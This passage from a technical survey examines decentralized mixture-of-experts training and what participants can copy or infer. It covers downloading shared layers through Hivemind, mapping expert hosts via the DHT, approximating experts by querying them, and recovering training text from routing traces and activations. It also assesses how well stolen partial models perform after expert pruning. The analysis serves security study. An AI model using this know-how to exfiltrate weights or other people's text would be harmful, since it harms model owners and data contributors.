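Ryabinin and Gusev also recommend experts that do more computation for each number they receive. The feed-forward blocks in their speed test have about 25,000 weights per input number, compared with 6,144 for an expert in DeepSeek-V3. If a developer merged DeepSeek-V3's experts in groups of eight and routed each token to one group, the arithmetic would stay the same and the traffic would fall to 4.2 MB. Each merged expert would need 4.9 GB for training, which still fits on a 12 GB card. However, the router could choose among only 32 options per layer instead of a vast number of combinations, and if the chosen server failed, there would be no other output to use.

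### Full copies and layer shards

Later projects mostly avoided this traffic by dividing the work differently. Peers that each hold a full copy of the model only need to average their weights or gradients occasionally, as in Hivemind's Quick Start example. Pan and colleagues describe several methods for this averaging. In Moshpit, peers average in small groups with changing members. DeDLOC adapts the averaging to computers of very different speeds. In DiLoCo, each peer trains alone for many steps between averages, and according to Cruz this remains stable for up to 500 steps.

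Most volunteers cannot host a full copy of a model, however. Cruz writes that three distributed models, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, required every peer to store the whole model. A Covenant-72B peer needs eight B200 data-center cards, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent.

Ryabinin had objected that when a model is split into layer shards, one failed computer would stop the chain, but he later co-authored Petals and SWARM, which both split models this way. Petals lets people run and fine-tune large models together. Each server chooses which layers to host based on its free memory, and stores them as 8-bit numbers to save space. SWARM, designed for training, assigns several computers to every stage, so a batch can bypass a slow or broken computer.

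By 2026, layer shards had advanced enough for the Macrocosmos team to start training Orion-100B with them. The team divided the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each, on 48 A100 cards in five American data centers. Training ran at about 65% of the speed that Cruz estimates for the same cards in one place. Because of the cost, the team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too few for a useful model.

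The team rented those cards itself and lists participation by untrusted strangers as a future step. It had tried that in June 2025 with an open 15-billion-parameter run in five stages, but overload and attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

### Experts without remote calls

Several designs from 2026 still divide the experts but don't call them over the internet for each token. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) places some of the experts and all the shared layers at each of several data centers. The sites train on their own data and average their common weights after a fixed number of steps. In one version, each site's router can choose only local experts. In another, it can choose any expert, but the site skips those it doesn't have.

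If DeepSeek-V3 were split over eight sites, with each expert stored at only one site, each site would send about 60 GB per round for the shared layers. This would take eight minutes on a 1 Gbps connection. Averaging full copies of the model would take more than five hours.

Sani and colleagues report smaller savings, at most 1.42 times less traffic than comparable methods with full copies. They tested quality on models of 54 million parameters, and in their design the experts hold a much smaller share of the weights in small models than in large ones. Giving each site fewer experts made the models worse, and keeping each expert at about four sites gave the best balance. They calculated their results for models of up to 100 billion parameters without training those models.

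*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes SPES, a method in which each computer trains only its own experts and the shared layers, which saves training memory and traffic. One test trained a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 experts on 16 computers with one graphics card each. Every computer receives the global model's parameters at the start of each round, apparently including the experts it doesn't train, so every participant seems to get a full copy of the model.

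In Parallax, each site stores some of the experts in full and a small imitation of each of the others. The imitations are 48 times smaller than real experts, and the sites regularly update them. When the router picks an expert from another site, its imitation supplies the output. Only the site that owns an expert, or a worker computer acting for that site, can change the real expert.

Durbin tested this on a model with 20 billion parameters. With four sites, the loss was 3.190, compared with 3.199 for ordinary training on the same number of tokens (lower is better). With eight sites and cheaper cards, it was 3.252, 3.3% worse than ordinary training. These are single runs, so the small advantage with four sites may be chance.

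In smaller tests, Durbin also measured whether separate routers stay in agreement. With close synchronization, routers at different sites still agreed on 96% of their choices at the end of training. When the sites synchronized only every 64 steps, agreement fell to 46%. Durbin warns that averaging experts under such conditions can merge ones that have learned different jobs.

Other expert-based designs include FlexOlmo, in which data owners train experts separately around a common public model, and B-MoE, which uses a blockchain to check experts' results.

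### PC-MoE

*PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) is closest to Learning@home, because it still calls remote experts during training. It is designed to let organizations with private data fine-tune a model together. The main tests use eight parties, each with its own data, its own router, its own copy of the shared layers (the "backbone") and one eighth of the experts.

The parties take turns, each running a batch through its own backbone. When the batch reaches an expert layer, that party's router picks the experts. The party sends the activations to the experts' hosts but keeps the text and the correct answers to itself. The backward pass works much as in Learning@home, with each host updating its own experts.

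In the paper's pseudocode, an expert's output goes back to the data owner, as in Learning@home. In the main text, the activation instead stays with the expert's host and continues through the host's own backbone and router until it needs an expert elsewhere. This saves traffic but lets the host see more of the calculation.

The parties never average their routers or backbones, so they end up with eight different models that share one pool of experts. This resembles a Learning@home project without synchronized routers, except that all eight start from the same pretrained model. As a result, only the fine-tuning changes to each backbone are private.

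Zhang and colleagues compared their method's accuracy on seven sets of test questions with the accuracy reached when each party trained alone and when all parties pooled their data to train one model.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Each party alone | PC-MoE | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 15.0% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 53.8% | 62.1% | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| SuperGLUE | 32.5% | 39.1% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
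| MMLU-Redux | 12.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| AGIEval | 12.5% | 24.1% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| BBH | 8.6% | 11.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| MedQA | 25.2% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Average of the seven | 22.8% | 38.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |

PC-MoE performs almost as well as pooling the data, but training alone isn't far behind. Much of PC-MoE's lead over training alone comes from SuperGLUE, and without it the lead averages only one percentage point.

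Averaged over the seven tests, a party training alone needed 31.8 GB of graphics memory at its peak, and a party in PC-MoE needed 10.7 GB, about a third as much. PC-MoE's memory use ranged from 18% of the solo figure on OpenBookQA to 49% on AGIEval. Experts make up 93% of this model's trainable weights, so dividing them among eight parties removes most of each party's memory load.

Zhang and colleagues tested privacy with gradient inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct training text from its gradients. They gave the attacker the gradients of every expert layer, which is more than a single party would normally receive, and tried to recover ten questions from each of three tests. The reconstructions scored 2% to 8% for overlap with the original words and zero for pairs of neighboring words. The samples in the paper are meaningless strings of words.

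This is good evidence of protection against that attack, but a host in PC-MoE also receives activations, which the attack didn't use. Zhang and colleagues argue that a host sees very few of them. In their example, the router picks two experts per token and there are eight parties, so each party has a 23% chance of hosting at least one chosen expert at a given layer. But the model has 16 expert layers, so if routing were random, each party would receive at least one activation from 98.6% of tokens.

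Their mathematical guarantee also depends on how likely parties are to work together. They assume that every additional conspirator multiplies the probability of a conspiracy by a factor γ, which is less than 1. For many parties, the risk compared with a fully shared model is then about

kγ / (n(1 − γ))

where k is the number of experts per token and n is the number of parties. With k = 2, n = 8 and γ = 0.5, the risk falls to a quarter. The assumption may be reasonable for eight hospitals that know each other. On an open network, where one person can register many machines, large groups of cooperating machines may not be rare at all.

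### Public runs on strangers' machines

Other designs have been used in public training runs over the internet. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes software for splitting a model across unreliable computers in a network that anyone can join. Pluralis, the company behind the software, has trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists that model among the largest decentralized ones, along with INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, and estimates that training them takes about a thousandth of the computing power used in centralized training.

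No published results have turned up from a finished run of this kind with experts spread over strangers' machines. The closest candidate is Connito, a project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Connito's *Subnet 102* describes a model whose groups of experts are on "many independent miners", or paid participants. According to its *Distributed System Design*, coordinators called validators send miners their experts and training data, then score the miners' updates and merge them into the model, in cycles of about nine minutes.

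Connito released a white paper in May 2026. TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper. Here’s what’s interesting about the subnet* describes the project as a system for adapting open models. Copying is less of a concern for open models. The model's size is unclear, as is whether miners also receive the router and the shared layers.

### Who holds which part

| Design | Experts | Router | Shared layers |
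|---|---|---|---|
| Learning@home | Divided among expert servers | Every trainer | Every trainer |
| Full copies (Hivemind's averaging, INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B) | Every peer has all | Every peer | Every peer |
| Layer shards (Petals, SWARM, Orion-100B), if used for a mixture-of-experts model | The host of a layer has all of that layer's experts | The host of the layer | Divided by layer |
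| FoMoE | Divided among sites, usually with several copies of each | Every site, in full or only for its own experts | Every site |
| SPES | Apparently every computer has all but trains only some | Every computer | Every computer |
| Parallax | Divided among sites, which also have small imitations of the rest | Every site | Every site |
| PC-MoE | Divided among the parties | Each party has its own version | Each party has its own version |
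| Connito | Divided among miners | Unclear | Unclear |

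## What each participant can see and copy

Every computer in Learning@home runs an expert server, a trainer and a DHT node, so each volunteer has the access that comes with all three roles. But for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary volunteers could host experts but would not be able to run trainers.

| Role | Has in full | Receives from others | Can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert server | The weights of its own experts | Activations and gradients for the inputs sent to those experts, and the trainers' network addresses | Nothing further |
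| Trainer | The router, the shared layers and its own text | Outputs and gradients from the experts it calls | Any expert's output for any input |
| DHT peer | The directory entries with keys close to its ID | Other peers' lookups | Any directory entry |

Ryabinin and Gusev designed Learning@home for capacity and fault tolerance, and they don't promise secrecy. Their comparison of training methods has columns for model size, speed, scalability, fault tolerance, newcomers and network needs, but none for privacy. They considered federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send encrypted updates that a server can decrypt only as an average. They judged it a poor fit because the encryption requires devices to communicate with each other and its overhead grows with the square of the number of devices. Their remarks on security cover attacks on the directory, hacked machines and false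 results, but they don't discuss peers who copy weights or read other people's text.

However, one use they propose would depend on secrecy. They suggest that participants could use the finished model in proportion to what they contributed, but a project can't enforce that if participants can copy the model.

### Expert servers

The owner of an expert server has the expert's weights in unencrypted memory. The owner can copy them without special software, because Hivemind's server can save experts to a folder named in its checkpoint_dir setting. One DeepSeek-V3 expert takes up 88 MB at two bytes per weight. A 12 GB card can train a dozen experts, which take up about 1 GB and make up 0.08% of the model's experts. The value of such a small part depends on how well the model works without the rest.

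Owners can also choose which experts they host, because Hivemind lets them specify exact grid addresses. An owner could therefore host a few experts, copy them, and move on to others. This is only useful if the owner receives already-trained weights, which depends on how the network transfers experts to new hosts.

The server receives the input vectors, the gradients, and the network address each request came from. It doesn't receive the text or the other experts' scores. But the gradients depend on which token came next, so they also contain some information about the text, most directly in the last layer.

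The *learning-at-home* code sends all of this over unencrypted network connections, so anyone who controls part of the route, such as an internet provider, could also record it.

### Trainers

A trainer has the whole router and all the shared layers, which total 34 GB for DeepSeek-V3. It sees its own text and every routing choice for that text, but not other trainers' text.

If the trainers use Hivemind's averaging tool to keep their shared layers in sync, someone who joins as a trainer can download an up-to-date copy of everything outside the experts before doing any work, and then leave. The download uses a call that Hivemind's *Index* of functions lists as rpc_download_state, and takes a few minutes or hours, depending on the connection.

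Experts are harder to collect, because the replies to forward and backward calls don't include their weights.

### DHT peers

Hivemind lets every peer read values from the DHT, including those it doesn't store itself. Any participant can therefore read the prefix entries row by row and map which peers host which experts, including the peers' network addresses.

Lookups also reveal a little about routing. The peer that stores the entry for "ffn.2.*" receives a request whenever a trainer considers row 2 without a recent copy of that entry. Trainers keep copies of entries they have already found, so most of their routing choices cause no lookup.

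An owner could strengthen it by changing the software to use an ID close to a chosen key, or by registering many IDs. Ryabinin and Gusev mention both kinds of attack: Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many peers, and eclipse attacks, in which hostile peers surround a target so that its requests reach only them. They used the standard Kademlia protocol for simplicity, but recommend hardened versions of the DHT for anyone concerned about these attacks.

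### Expert weights in the directory

In the Learning@home paper, servers also save their experts' latest weights in the DHT so that other peers can take over when a host leaves. Any peer can read any entry, so any peer could download every expert in the model.

DeepSeek-V3's expert weights would total 1.3 terabytes. A volunteer with a 100-megabit connection could download them in about 29 hours without hosting an expert or sending a query. The first and last experts would come from versions of the model more than a day apart, but that would matter less as training slowed down. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because any host that takes over an expert has to be able to decrypt its weights, and anyone can take over an expert.

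Even peers that never requested an expert would store some. If a network of 10,000 peers stored the weights of each of DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 experts on five peers, the average peer would hold about seven experts that belonged to other servers.

But the software doesn't seem to work this way. Ryabinin and Gusev list the directory's entries in an appendix, with keys for server addresses and prefixes but none for weights. In their 2020 code, the part of the server that regularly updates the directory publishes only the experts' names, a network address and a port number.

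Hivemind's documentation also suggests that servers don't publish their experts' weights. It describes a server as doing two things, answering requests and publishing the status of its experts, and the checkpoint folder is local. An early version says the server "periodically uploads experts into DHT", but this probably means announcing the experts rather than uploading their weights, because the next lines describe the DHT as a store of metadata.

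A user's question on GitHub, where the developers publish the code, supports this reading. The user asked how to add a function for downloading each expert's weights from other participants, which would be unnecessary if the library already kept the weights in the directory. Hivemind is still in development, and version 1.1.12 is dated January 2026 on PyPI, the main index of Python software (*Security for hivemind 1.1.12*, 2026). On this evidence, current Hivemind most likely saves experts only on the host's own disk.

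Bandwidth may be one reason. A server that held a dozen DeepSeek-V3 experts and sent each one to five peers every ten minutes would need 70 megabits per second for the copying alone, which is most of a volunteer's connection.

Besides forward and backward calls, a server answers a call named get_info, which almost certainly returns a description of the expert and not its weights. Hivemind's documentation describes the reply as metadata that trainers use to check shapes, and the client in the 2020 code reads only the input format, the output format and the names of any extra arguments. One line on the same documentation page is confusing because it says that the call returns "expert parameters and stats", and "parameters" usually means weights in machine learning.

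Keeping weights out of the directory makes them harder to copy, but it also gives up some of the fault tolerance the paper describes. If a host disappears permanently and nobody else has its files, the network loses whatever that host's expert had learned. If a project wants replacements to continue from where the old host stopped, it has to add a way to send weights to strangers, and a hostile peer can then request them too.

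### Approximating an expert from its answers

A trainer can learn how an expert behaves without having its weights, because the server runs the expert on any vector the trainer sends. The 2020 server code doesn't check who is calling, and none of the server settings in Hivemind's documentation limits how many requests a trainer may send. With enough pairs of inputs and outputs, a trainer could train its own network to give similar outputs.

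Each answer from a DeepSeek-V3 expert reveals a lot, because it contains 7,168 numbers. After 6,144 inputs, a trainer would have as many numbers as the expert has weights. But the outputs depend on the weights nonlinearly, so nobody can simply solve for the weights, and a good approximation might take far more inputs.

A trainer collects examples anyway during honest work. If a thousand trainers shared a run of a trillion tokens and routing were balanced, each would send every expert about 31 million inputs. These would be the kind the expert handles in practice, because they come from real text passed through the real shared layers and router. A server couldn't easily tell a trainer who keeps the outputs from one who discards them, and limiting requests would slow down both.

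The main obstacle is the number of experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a million inputs were enough to approximate each one. The inputs and outputs would come to 29 GB per expert and 426 terabytes for all 14,848, more than 300 times the size of the weights themselves. Receiving the outputs alone would take over six months on a 100-megabit connection. The trainer would then have to train 14,848 approximations, which takes a lot of computing power.

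The experts also keep changing during training, so answers collected over months come from many versions of the same expert. The trainer would have to keep collecting, or wait until training ended and hope the servers were still running.

Small errors also add up. An approximation of an expert is most reliable on inputs like those it was trained on. If every approximation in a layer is slightly wrong, the next layer receives slightly unusual activations, its router may pick different experts, and the differences can grow over 58 layers. Querying is therefore a more plausible way to fill in a few experts missing from a stolen set than to copy a whole model. Nobody appears to have published a test on a network like Learning@home, so it is unknown how well querying would work even for filling in missing experts.

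### Recovering text from routing traces

The choice of experts also reveals what a text says. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested this in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers, 32 experts per layer and top-4 routing. They assume the attacker sees only a routing trace, which records the unordered set of four experts chosen for each token at each layer. The attacker doesn't see the activations, the experts' outputs or the router's scores.

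They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and recorded the traces. They then trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the text from the traces. A simple decoder that used one token's trace at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A transformer that used the traces of all 32 tokens together identified 91.2% correctly on unseen text, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time.

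The better decoder can use neighboring tokens to infer one that is unclear on its own. A routing trace is only a list of expert numbers, but Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that anyone running such a model should guard it as carefully as the text itself.

A full trace reveals so much because it carries more information than is needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, or 15.1 bits of information per layer and 363 bits over 24 layers. Real choices are less varied, and Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements for each layer add up to 206 bits. This is still an upper limit, because choices at different layers partly repeat the same information. But identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes only 17.6 bits, far below that limit.

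A single expert server can see only whether a token came to its expert, which happens for one token in eight when the load is balanced.

| What the observer sees in gpt-oss-20b | Choices seen per token | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 layers | 96 | 206 bits |
| One full layer | 4 | 15.1 bits |
| One expert | 1 in every 8 tokens | 0.54 bits |

Even a full layer isn't enough to tell all tokens apart, since there are more than five times as many tokens as possible choices. The figure for one expert is also too high, because it assumes that the server can detect the tokens it didn't receive. The server only gets a batch of vectors, which doesn't show where tokens were skipped. In DeepSeek-V3, where an expert receives one token in 32, the limit would be 0.20 bits.

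In Learning@home, only the trainer sees a full trace, and the trainer already has the text. An outsider who watches the trainer's connection might recover a nearly full trace. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that when each expert has its own machine, an observer can identify the expert by seeing which machine is active. The addresses a trainer contacts would then reveal its routing even if the messages were encrypted. However, trainers send many tokens at once and have many batches in progress, so the observer would first have to work out which calls belong to which token.

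Several expert servers could also pool what they see. Someone who ran a tenth of the experts in gpt-oss-20b would see about 10 of the 96 expert choices for each token, but would have to match up requests from different layers. How much text they could recover is unknown. Nuriyev and Kulp used all 24 layers for their main results and didn't measure reconstruction from partial traces, because that would have required training new decoders.

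They did test the decoder with a share of the observed choices replaced by random experts. This made it less accurate but didn't stop it from working. The test is only a rough guide to partial traces, since a missing choice is different from a wrong one. Their comparison of layers is more useful. The choices in layers 1 to 7 largely repeat one another, while those around layer 11 have less in common with the rest. A group of hostile servers would therefore probably learn more if their experts were spread across the model's layers than if they were all in the early layers.

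The decoder also needs examples of text with matching traces, which Nuriyev and Kulp produced with the same model they attacked. They didn't test whether a decoder works on other models, or how it performs on much longer texts. In a volunteer network, anyone who runs a trainer can produce examples from their own text. But the router keeps changing during training, so a decoder trained one week might be out of date the next. The attack is better suited to a finished model that answers users' questions, because its router stays the same.

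### Recovering text from activations and weights

An expert server sees little of the routing trace, but it receives the full activation vector for every token sent to its expert, which Nuriyev and Kulp's attacker didn't have. The router uses this same vector to pick experts, so the vector contains at least as much information as the layer's routing choice, and in practice far more.

Nuriyev and Kulp cite two earlier results that suggest this is enough to recover text. In one, a trained decoder reconstructed text from embeddings of whole sentences. The other is a mathematical argument that different texts almost never produce exactly the same activations in standard transformers, so in principle an activation identifies the text behind it. Neither result measures how well an expert server could recover text from scattered activations from one layer. Recovery would probably be easiest in the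 early layers, where the model has changed the token's original vector least. A peer that also runs a trainer has the embedding table and shared layers, and can generate as many examples as it needs to train a decoder.

The text is protected mainly because most tokens go to experts hosted by others, and this protection weakens quickly as one owner hosts more experts. With random routing, an owner with a dozen DeepSeek-V3 experts would receive at least one activation from about a third of all tokens. An owner with 22 experts in different layers, only 0.15% of the total, would receive one from half. An owner therefore needs far fewer experts to read much of the network's traffic than to copy much of the model. Hosts of Hivemind's transformer experts need even fewer, since each request contains the activations of a whole text.

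Copied weights can also reveal training text, because language models memorize some of what they are trained on. Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that the shared layers learn from every training record, while each expert learns only from the records routed to it. A stolen expert can therefore have directly memorized only part of the data.

Their method, RAPTOR, reduces memorization with differential privacy, which limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one record. Earlier methods treated the whole model as a single block, and the noise obscured the experts' small updates. RAPTOR trains the shared layers and the experts in alternating steps. It protects one expert layer at a time, and each record can update only one expert in that layer, even though several experts process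 it. The privacy guarantee for all the experts in the layer together is therefore no weaker than for one.

Adding noise to the updates wouldn't stop a hostile expert server from reading text during training. Dm and colleagues assume that outsiders see only the finished model, and that the gradients and the assignment of records to experts stay hidden. In Learning@home, the expert server receives the activations and gradients before anyone adds noise to the update, and the server's owner would also be responsible for adding it.

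### Comparison with the PC-MoE privacy test

Nuriyev and Kulp's 91.2% does not necessarily contradict the near-zero leakage that Zhang and colleagues reported for PC-MoE, because the two attacks used different information. Nuriyev and Kulp's attack used only routing traces, while the PC-MoE test used gradient inversion, which worked only from gradients.

The attackers also had different amounts of preparation. Gradient inversion typically starts from a guess at the text and adjusts that guess until it would produce the observed gradients. Nuriyev and Kulp trained their decoder on 100 million tokens of examples before applying it to unknown text. The scores also differ, since one counts words in common and the other counts exact tokens in the right positions. One test used a model during fine-tuning, while the other used a finished model.

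A party in PC-MoE that holds an eighth of the experts in each layer would see about 4 of the 32 routing choices for each token, along with the corresponding activations. That is much less routing information than Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder had, but the activations may more than make up for it. Neither test covers this combination. Testing it would require training a decoder on only the activations and routing choices that one party receives.

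## How well a model works when experts are missing

A peer that copies the experts on its own machine has only part of the model, and how useful that part is depends on how well the model works without the missing experts. This assumes the peer also has the router and the shared layers, since the experts can do little without them. Most of the evidence comes from pruning, in which developers delete experts from a trained model to save memory.

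### What happens when a chosen expert is missing

A Learning@home trainer detects a missing expert only after calling it, so it averages the outputs it does receive. Someone who has stolen a model without all its experts knows in advance which are missing and can exclude them from routing. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for keeping models online when hardware fails, does this with DeepSeek-V3. It sets the scores of lost experts to minus infinity just before the router picks its top eight, so the router selects the next-best experts instead.

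Lasby and colleagues call the main effect of such a swap the substitution error. If expert j is missing and expert i replaces it, the error is

gⱼ(x) fⱼ(x) − gᵢ′(x) fᵢ(x)

Replacing a missing expert causes an error equal to what that expert would have added to the layer's output minus what the replacement adds. The replacement's output is weighted by its new gate value, gᵢ′(x). A second, usually smaller error comes from renormalization, which shifts the gate values of the other chosen experts slightly so that the total is still 1.

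Suppose the router picks experts 3 and 9 for a token, with gate values 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs, shortened to two numbers each, are (1, 2) and (4, 0). The layer's output is 0.7 × (1, 2) + 0.3 × (4, 0) = (1.9, 1.4). If expert 9 is missing, expert 5 takes its place and the gate values become 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares a replacement that resembles expert 9 with one that does nearly the opposite.

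| | Similar replacement | Opposite replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Output of expert 5 | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| New output of the layer | (1.4, 1.8) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Substitution error | (0.6, −0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Renormalization error | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| Total error | (0.5, −0.4) | (1.7, 0) |
| Length of the error compared with the original output | 27% | 72% |

The replacement had a lower score than the missing expert, so its gate value can't be higher than the missing expert's was. The length of the substitution error is therefore at most

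gⱼ(x) (‖fⱼ(x)‖ + ‖fᵢ(x)‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. An expert with a small gate value does little damage by its absence unless the outputs are very large. With eight experts per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, the average gate value is only an eighth. The layer also adds the experts' combined output to the vector it received, so much of that vector passes through unchanged.

If a thief has a random half of the experts, then at each layer the average token loses four of its eight chosen experts, and only one token in 256 keeps all eight. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that these losses can reinforce each other. If two missing experts would each have added a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the squared error from losing both is 4, twice the sum of the separate errors. In GLM-4.5-Air,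 a model with 128 experts per layer, their terms for pairs of experts averaged a third the size of those for single experts.

### Removing the least useful experts

Lasby and colleagues' pruning method, REAP, runs sample text through the whole model and gives each expert a score:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that use expert j

It then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. The method was tested on two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2, with no further training. The table shows the results, in percent, after removing half the experts with this method and with a simpler one that removes the least-used experts.

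| Model | Test | Full model | REAP | Least-used removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Code generation | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
| | Fixing bugs in real software | 54.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| | Tool use | 69.0 | 67.4 | 19.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | Code generation | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| | Fixing bugs in real software | 55.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| | Tool use | 66.6 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
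| | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

With REAP, neither model lost more than two percentage points on code generation, but Kimi-K2 lost 10 points on tool use and 14 on multiple-choice questions. When Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to prune using a sample of general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and some pruned models scored zero.

Newer methods do better. Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, also accounts for pairs of experts that work together. They tested it on three models of up to 122 billion parameters, removing up to half the experts. At the highest removal rates, it beat REAP in every test of coding agents, by 2.8% on average. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the experts that best reproduce each layer's original output,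 then adjusts their weights. The reported gains over the best earlier methods reach about 15 points on two Qwen3 models and are largest when few experts remain.

Removing three quarters of the experts usually makes a model noticeably worse. *SlimWise* (2026) reports that REAP largely preserved the accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when it removed 25% of the experts, but that accuracy fell substantially on all four tests when it removed 75%.

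A smaller set of experts can be enough for a single subject. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, kept half the experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same layout as DeepSeek-V3. They chose which experts to keep using 25 sample problems from one subject, with the model's own answers, and tested the pruned model on both that subject and others.

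| Experts chosen for | Competition math | Coding | Science | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 |
| Math | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 |
| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 |

Each half-model is nearly as good as the full one in its own subject and much worse in most others. A thief who wants a general assistant therefore needs more of the experts than one who wants only a math solver.

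### Removing experts at random

These results overstate how well the model would work for an ordinary thief. The researchers used the whole model to find out which experts they could remove, whereas a host has only the experts that were placed on its machine. Random removal is therefore the fairer comparison.

Dong and colleagues included a random baseline for both DeepSeek models. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used six random selections of experts for each of two smaller models, so its results also show how much performance varies between random selections. The paper's own method chooses experts using two collections of general text. The ± figures are standard deviations.

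| Model | Experts removed | Full model | Chosen experts kept | Random experts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 50% | 54.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| | 75% | 54.1 | 49.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 67.2 | 66.6 | 17.4 |
| | 75% | 67.2 | 45.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 25% | not reported | 66.2 | 64.5 ± 4.1 |
| | 50% | not reported | 59.8 | 53.5 ± 6.0 |
| | 75% | not reported | 44.8 | 41.7 ± 2.1 |
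| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 25% | not reported | 68.3 | 56.8 ± 11.6 |
| | 50% | not reported | 60.6 | 48.8 ± 8.2 |
| | 75% | not reported | 44.8 | 40.3 ± 2.5 |

The figures for the two large models are averages over eight tests, most of which require long answers. With a random half of its experts, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved almost no competition math problems but scored 54% on medical exam questions, compared with 88% for the full model. With a random quarter, it scored close to zero on everything except multiple-choice science questions, where it got 27%, about the same as guessing.

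Guessing would average about 37.5% on the six multiple-choice tests used for the smaller models. With 75% of the experts removed, these models scored only seven points above that, even when the experts were carefully chosen.

Using the wrong text to choose which experts to keep can be worse than choosing them at random. When Dong and colleagues used Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, to pick half of DeepSeek-R1's experts, the model scored zero on competition math and coding. With a random half, it scored 8% on math and 21% on coding.

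Models also got worse in two other tests that removed parts at random. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026), randomly removing two of the eight experts in each layer of Mixtral, an older model, raised its perplexity from 4.78 to 8.31. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) REAP removed the same number and kept 98% of the model's average accuracy. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), removing a random quarter of the neurons inside a Qwen3 model's experts cut its scores on two coding tests and one math test to 0.61% or less, while choosing the neurons by rank kept the scores between 80.6% and 95%. This is harsher than losing whole experts because it damages every expert, so the router can't avoid the damage.

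### A milder result for DeepSeek-V3

Li and colleagues found much less damage in DeepSeek-V3. They removed experts at regular intervals, such as every second one, and in a separate test removed the experts each task used most.

| Share of experts lost | Average of ten scores, evenly spaced | Average of ten scores, most-used | Grade-school math, evenly spaced | Grade-school math, most-used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
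| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1/32 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 1/8 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| 1/4 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/2 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 11.1 |

Losing every second expert lowered scores by only five points on average, whereas losing a random half of the experts lowered them by more than 30 in Dong and colleagues' tests. The choice of tests probably explains much of this difference. Nine of Li and colleagues' ten scores come from multiple-choice tests, which need no written answer. In a long answer, each wrong token becomes part of the text the model continues from. Lasby and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-30B, where pruned models' predictions moved further from the original's as the answers got longer.

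Li and colleagues also removed experts in one fixed pattern, with the same expert numbers in every layer, which may have hurt the model less than a typical random draw would. Neither paper shows how well a random half of DeepSeek-V3 would work across all uses. The result is clearer for small losses, where someone with 31 of every 32 experts has a model that performs almost like the original on these tests.

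### A few experts the model can't do without

How well the model works may depend on which experts happen to be missing, because a handful are far more important than the rest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experts whose outputs contain extremely large values among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and ten in DeepSeek-R1.

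Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten "super experts" reduced its average on five math, science and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing ten experts at random left it at 75.5%. Removing Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts cut its score on grade-school math from 90% to 42%.

Su and colleagues attribute the damage to disrupted attention. Super experts produce very large values that carry over into nearly all later layers, where they create attention sinks, which are tokens on which attention concentrates regardless of their meaning. Without the super experts, the sinks disappear and attention is spread differently over the text throughout the model.

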